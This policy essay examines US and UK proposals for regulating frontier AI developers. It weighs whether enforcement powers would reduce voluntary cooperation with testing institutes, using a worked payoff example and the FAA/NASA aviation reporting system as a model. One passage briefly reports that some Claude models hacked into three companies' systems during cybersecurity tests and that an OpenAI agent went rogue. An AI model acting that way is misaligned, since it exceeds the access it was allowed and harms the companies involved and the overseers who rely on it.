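None of these bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who backs FRONTIER, hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

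Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the chances of some kind of law. They will still need Republican support, since most bills take 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

FRONTIER probably has the best chance of becoming law in some form. It requires the least of developers, and three Republicans sponsored the July version. The revised bill will need to win back at least some of them. Obernolte has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, so the removal of the provision that would have done this may be part of why he has not sponsored the revised bill.

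SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a current Republican sponsor, but the support of one House member leaves it far from the 60 votes it would need in the Senate. Its emergency power and incident reports could well end up in another bill. Its limits on capability growth will be much harder to pass because they would directly slow the companies.

MONITOR is unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because he has preferred voluntary arrangements. Industry may instead support a milder bill, such as the draft Anthropic has circulated. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers that draft much weaker than FRONTIER.

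Any bargain would most likely be over state law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The sponsors of all three current bills have refused to override stronger state laws, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate opposes trading them for weaker federal standards. If Republicans insist on an override, supporters of a federal approver will have to decide how much state protection they would give up to get one.

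## Enforcement powers and developers' willingness to cooperate

Nearly every British and American proposal for a regulator would let someone punish a developer or delay a release. Opponents reply that developers voluntarily give testing institutes much of their information, and will stop if it can cost them money. If so, an institute that gained legal power would lose some of its access to information, though it would need both to approve safety protocols.

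### Why legal power might cost an institute its access

If an engineer at a frontier developer notices that a new model's safeguards fail against a certain kind of request, the engineer can currently call someone at AISI and ask for a second opinion. If AISI could delay the release, the company's lawyers would want to approve that call first, and many would advise against it. The company would still hand over whatever information the law required, but its engineers would no longer tell AISI where to look, which is probably the most useful thing an insider can tell a tester. AISI would then find fewer flaws, and the public could end up less safe under the stricter law.

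A country with few frontier developers of its own also has to worry that foreign ones will stay away. Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, raised this concern on the BBC on December 6, 2026, when he rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He feared that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Reynolds also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, which he thought would be counterproductive. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to remove the risks (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

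Reynolds's argument is partly about security. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he accepts that more capable models create dangers but argues that Britain would need those same models to deal with them. This is a serious point, because a hospital is worse off if its attackers have the latest model and its own security staff do not.

The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had instead called for independent evaluation before commercial release to become an established requirement, comparing it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

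Reynolds's warning could apply to two kinds of access. One is AISI's early access to unreleased models, and the other is the use of released models by British companies and the public. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials also fear they could lose the early access if a new regulator is created. A developer could withdraw either kind of access without withdrawing the other.

### What developers give and what they get

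Developers give the institutes several things that neither British law nor federal American law requires:

- **Early models.** In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle, a Reuters reporter, that AISI had pre-release access to almost every frontier model from Western companies. He said only the United States had the same.
- **Versions with safeguards removed.** Without these, testers see only what the filters let through.
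- **Engineers' time.** OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while the US center tested GPT-5.6.
- **Candid reports of flaws.** In July 2026 Anthropic announced that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that one of its agents had gone rogue.

In return, developers get skilled testing at no charge, some of it by people with secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan describes the institute as working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. Developers can also cite a respected outside tester in their system cards, and they earn some goodwill from two governments.

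The cooperation argument is mostly about candor. Parliament or Congress could compel developers to provide the first two items on the list and make an engineer attend a meeting, but they would struggle to make the engineer volunteer information. The drug company officers Braithwaite heard about answered only the questions inspectors asked.

Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants a frontier AI regulator but accepts that companies may fear it would use what they tell AISI against them. Ritchie is equally worried about relying on goodwill. If AISI warns a company about a new risk, someone later harmed by the company's model could use that warning in a negligence claim. A developer may therefore have a reason to limit its contact with AISI even if there is no regulator.

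### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how enforcement changes a developer's choice. Suppose a developer has found a flaw in an unreleased model. If it tells the institute, it gets help worth $3 million and spends $1 million on staff time and paperwork. It gains a net $2 million by disclosing and nothing by keeping quiet, so it discloses.

If the institute can delay a release, and disclosure carries a 20% chance of a delay that would lose the developer 20, the expected loss from delay is 4. The gain of 2 from disclosing becomes a net loss of 2, so the developer does better not to disclose.

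But a government that can delay a release can also punish concealment. If there is a 10% chance that someone discovers the hidden flaw, and the penalty for hiding it is 30, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is 3, which makes disclosure the better choice for the developer again.

| | Developer discloses | Developer keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 3 − 1 = +2 | 0 |
| Possible delay | 2 − (20% × 20) = −2 | 0 |
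| Possible delay, and a penalty for concealment | −2 | −(10% × 30) = −3 |

So the cooperation argument holds for a regulator that can delay releases but rarely finds what developers hide. With a penalty of 30, disclosure is the better choice for a developer only if the chance of discovery is above about 7%. A regulator with too few experts might not reach that rate.

Serious flaws, which a regulator most needs to know about, require a larger penalty for silence. If a flaw is so serious that disclosing it brings a 60% chance of delay, the developer expects to lose 10 by reporting it. At the same 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would have to exceed 100. Under a flat fine, developers would therefore report minor flaws but not dangerous ones.

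The developer's third choice is not to test for the flaw. It then has nothing to disclose or conceal, so it scores 0, which is better than either −2 or −3. A law that punishes only concealment therefore discourages testing. To prevent this, the law must either require the tests or treat disclosure leniently enough that developers still have a reason to run them.

Developers have other reasons to be honest. Many people at these companies care about safety, and a hidden flaw can damage a company's reputation if an attacker finds it. A developer that depends on government contracts may value its relationship with officials far more than the help it gets with one flaw.

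### Lapses without any penalties

AISI has not had reliable access even though it can't punish anyone, which suggests that fear of punishment is not the main threat to cooperation.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI that access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models the month before. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. According to Politico, companies also feared setting a precedent that other countries would ask them to follow. By that autumn, however, the British and American institutes were testing a new Claude model before its release.

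Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and gave the model to AISI only afterward, Time reported that August. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was honoring them.

In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing, and there was a 17-day hold at the White House's request. Companies faced no British penalty for any of these lapses, which happened because testing was inconvenient, companies worried about precedent, or another government objected.

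These cases don't prove that penalties would do no harm. A defender of the voluntary system can argue that lapses would have been more common with a regulator in the background, and this can't be tested. But companies still talk to AISI even though the UK already has many regulators. In February 2026 Narayan told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AISI coordinates with Ofcom, the online safety regulator, which can impose large fines on technology companies (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Ritchie adds that companies trust AISI not to pass confidential information to Ofcom or the competition authority.

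At the same hearing, Narayan said he saw no need to change AISI's design because its access was "unparalleled". In August he told Sandle that Britain would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public well enough. The White House made its request the following month, and by then the access that ministers had cited as a reason not to legislate depended partly on a decision in Washington.

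### Whether developers would leave Britain

Developers have sometimes kept products out of a market because of its rules. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and better privacy information. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models in the European Union because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. So Reynolds's fear is reasonable, though the Italian case suggests that a company may choose to meet a clear demand rather than give up a large market.

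Most leading developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, although the AI Office can now fine them. Britain has less leverage, with roughly a sixth of the EU's population, so developers may not accept as much from it as they do from the EU.

Developers' willingness to cooperate depends a lot on what the law requires. Most Western developers already let AISI test their models before releasing them in Britain. OpenAI seems unlikely to give up its British customers over a law requiring such tests, unless it expected dozens of other countries to copy the rule. A law that let a minister block models without clear criteria would give developers a much stronger reason to launch elsewhere first. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, argues in Constantin's article that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

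The US government may threaten British access more than the developers do. The White House requested the autumn hold when Britain had no law requiring testing, so avoiding such a law gives Britain only limited protection.

### How American aviation separates reporting from punishment

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem for 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an unclear approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines.

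The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 it asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. This became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or notices a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, and warn the FAA or the industry if they see a hazard. The FAA's regulations bar it from using the reports to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA passes on.

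The FAA may still learn about a mistake in some other way, for example from radar records. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets all of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
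- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They are not a random sample of what goes wrong, so nobody can calculate accident risks from them, but they show that people will report their mistakes in an industry with a strict enforcer. Many pilots report to protect themselves from suspension, so the FAA's power to suspend them is part of the reason they report. A government without power over AI developers could not offer them leniency in exchange for reporting.

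This system would be hard to copy for AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a flaw in the latest cyber-capable model could only have come from one of a few companies. Developers would have to rely on legal limits on how officials use a report instead of anonymity. A pilot's mistake is also usually over by the time the report arrives, whereas a flawed model may still be on sale.

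The FAA has a separate program for companies, which is a closer match for AI developers. An airline can avoid a fine by reporting its own violation before the FAA finds it, stopping it immediately and making a lasting fix. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that 46 of its Boeing 737s had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselage, but an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. Leniency for disclosure is safe only if someone checks whether the company has fixed the problem, and the leniency ends if it hasn't.

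### What developers say they would accept

Two of the leading developers have asked for regulation, though of quite different kinds.

In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces with comments. The blueprint would make the US center's evaluations compulsory for the most capable models once the center had enough expertise. Developers would publish the findings and their responses, hire outside auditors every year, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns about severe risks. But the center would not "approve or block deployments". A developer could release a model against the center's advice and be held accountable later, through bad publicity or liability for severe harm.

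Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, would give the government more power by letting officials stop or discourage releases that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. But the company also warns against heavy-handed regulatory power.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's five principles, including placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies.

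Under that last proposal, the evaluator in the worked example would sit in the developer's meetings and read its internal messages, and might have a 50% chance of noticing a hidden flaw. The developer's expected loss from staying silent would then be 15 instead of 3, and even a fairly modest penalty would make disclosure the better choice.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that will hold back their smaller rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the plan, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn such accusations before.

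The Institute for Security and Technology has similar worries about OpenAI's blueprint. It compares compulsory audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up would reach just as it got to the frontier. It also points out that the center would develop its tests with the companies, using measurements they supply. Whoever shapes the tests has a large say in what counts as dangerous, even if Congress writes a neutral law. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, which could leave a gap if Congress removed the state laws before the center's methods were ready.

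There is some evidence that Anthropic isn't only trying to hamper its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training, and a company with only that aim would be unlikely to slow itself down first. However, Hashim considers the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated much weaker than FRONTIER, and a draft bill is better evidence than an essay of what a company will support.

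Developers' motives for supporting regulation matter less to the cooperation argument than they might seem to. A company that supports compulsory testing because it would burden start-ups will still submit its own models. Suspicion of developers' motives is a good reason to keep them from writing the standard, but it isn't evidence that they would stop cooperating with a regulator. The more important limit is that OpenAI and Anthropic addressed these plans mainly to the American government. Their willingness to accept an American regulator is weak evidence that they would also accept a British one.

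### Access duties, protected disclosures and a wall

Lawmakers could try to protect cooperation in several ways, and each works on a different part of the developer's choice.

A legal duty of access, which the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends for Britain, would stop developers from skipping a test because it was inconvenient. It would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would also be fairer to cooperative companies, which now spend time on testing that less cooperative rivals can avoid. Testers would see more, so they would be more likely to find a hidden flaw. But developers would have to provide only what the statute names. A developer could deliver the model on the last permitted day, answer each question narrowly and leave AISI to find the weak spot without help.

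**Protection for disclosures** is the best way to get candor. Suppose the law promised that a flaw would not delay a release if the developer reported it promptly and fixed it within two weeks. If that cut the chance of delay from 20% to 5%, the developer would gain 1 by disclosing, which is more than it would gain by keeping quiet or by not looking for flaws. The conditions could follow the FAA's, with a short deadline for reporting and no protection for deliberate or repeated violations.

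Before it creates any regulator, Parliament could address the negligence problem that Ritchie describes by barring people from using a developer's report to AISI as evidence in a lawsuit. People could still prove the same facts in other ways, but some victims would find their cases harder to win.

Employees who report risks need protection too. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, whistleblower rules are among the easiest parts of OpenAI's blueprint to turn into law, since American finance has had such rules for years. But the blueprint does not define "severe risk", so employees could not be sure before making a report that the law would cover it.

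Ritchie's answer is a wall between testers and enforcers. AISI and the regulator would be separate bodies with strict limits on what they share, as NASA and the FAA are. Ritchie says financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. In the worked example, a developer would risk less by telling AISI about a flaw, but the regulator would also be less likely to discover a flaw the developer hides.

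The wall between AISI and the regulator would also be incomplete, because AISI publishes many of its findings and the regulator can read them. Developers would then have a reason to press AISI to publish less. The law could deal with this by requiring AISI to publish its own test results for every model on a fixed schedule, regardless of whom they embarrassed, and to keep a company's confidential reports to itself unless the company left a dangerous flaw unfixed.

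These measures work best together. A duty of access gives AISI the models, but developers won't be candid unless their disclosures are protected. That protection means little unless developers would otherwise be penalized for what they disclose. The wall between AISI and an enforcer is the least useful measure on its own, since there is no enforcer yet.

AISI could also become less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it has much to offer besides pre-release testing, such as research on identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. The more of its value comes from such work, the less Britain would lose if a developer responded to a new law by withholding early access. AISI would still need early access to models to judge a developer's protocol properly, because a flaw found after release may already have done harm.
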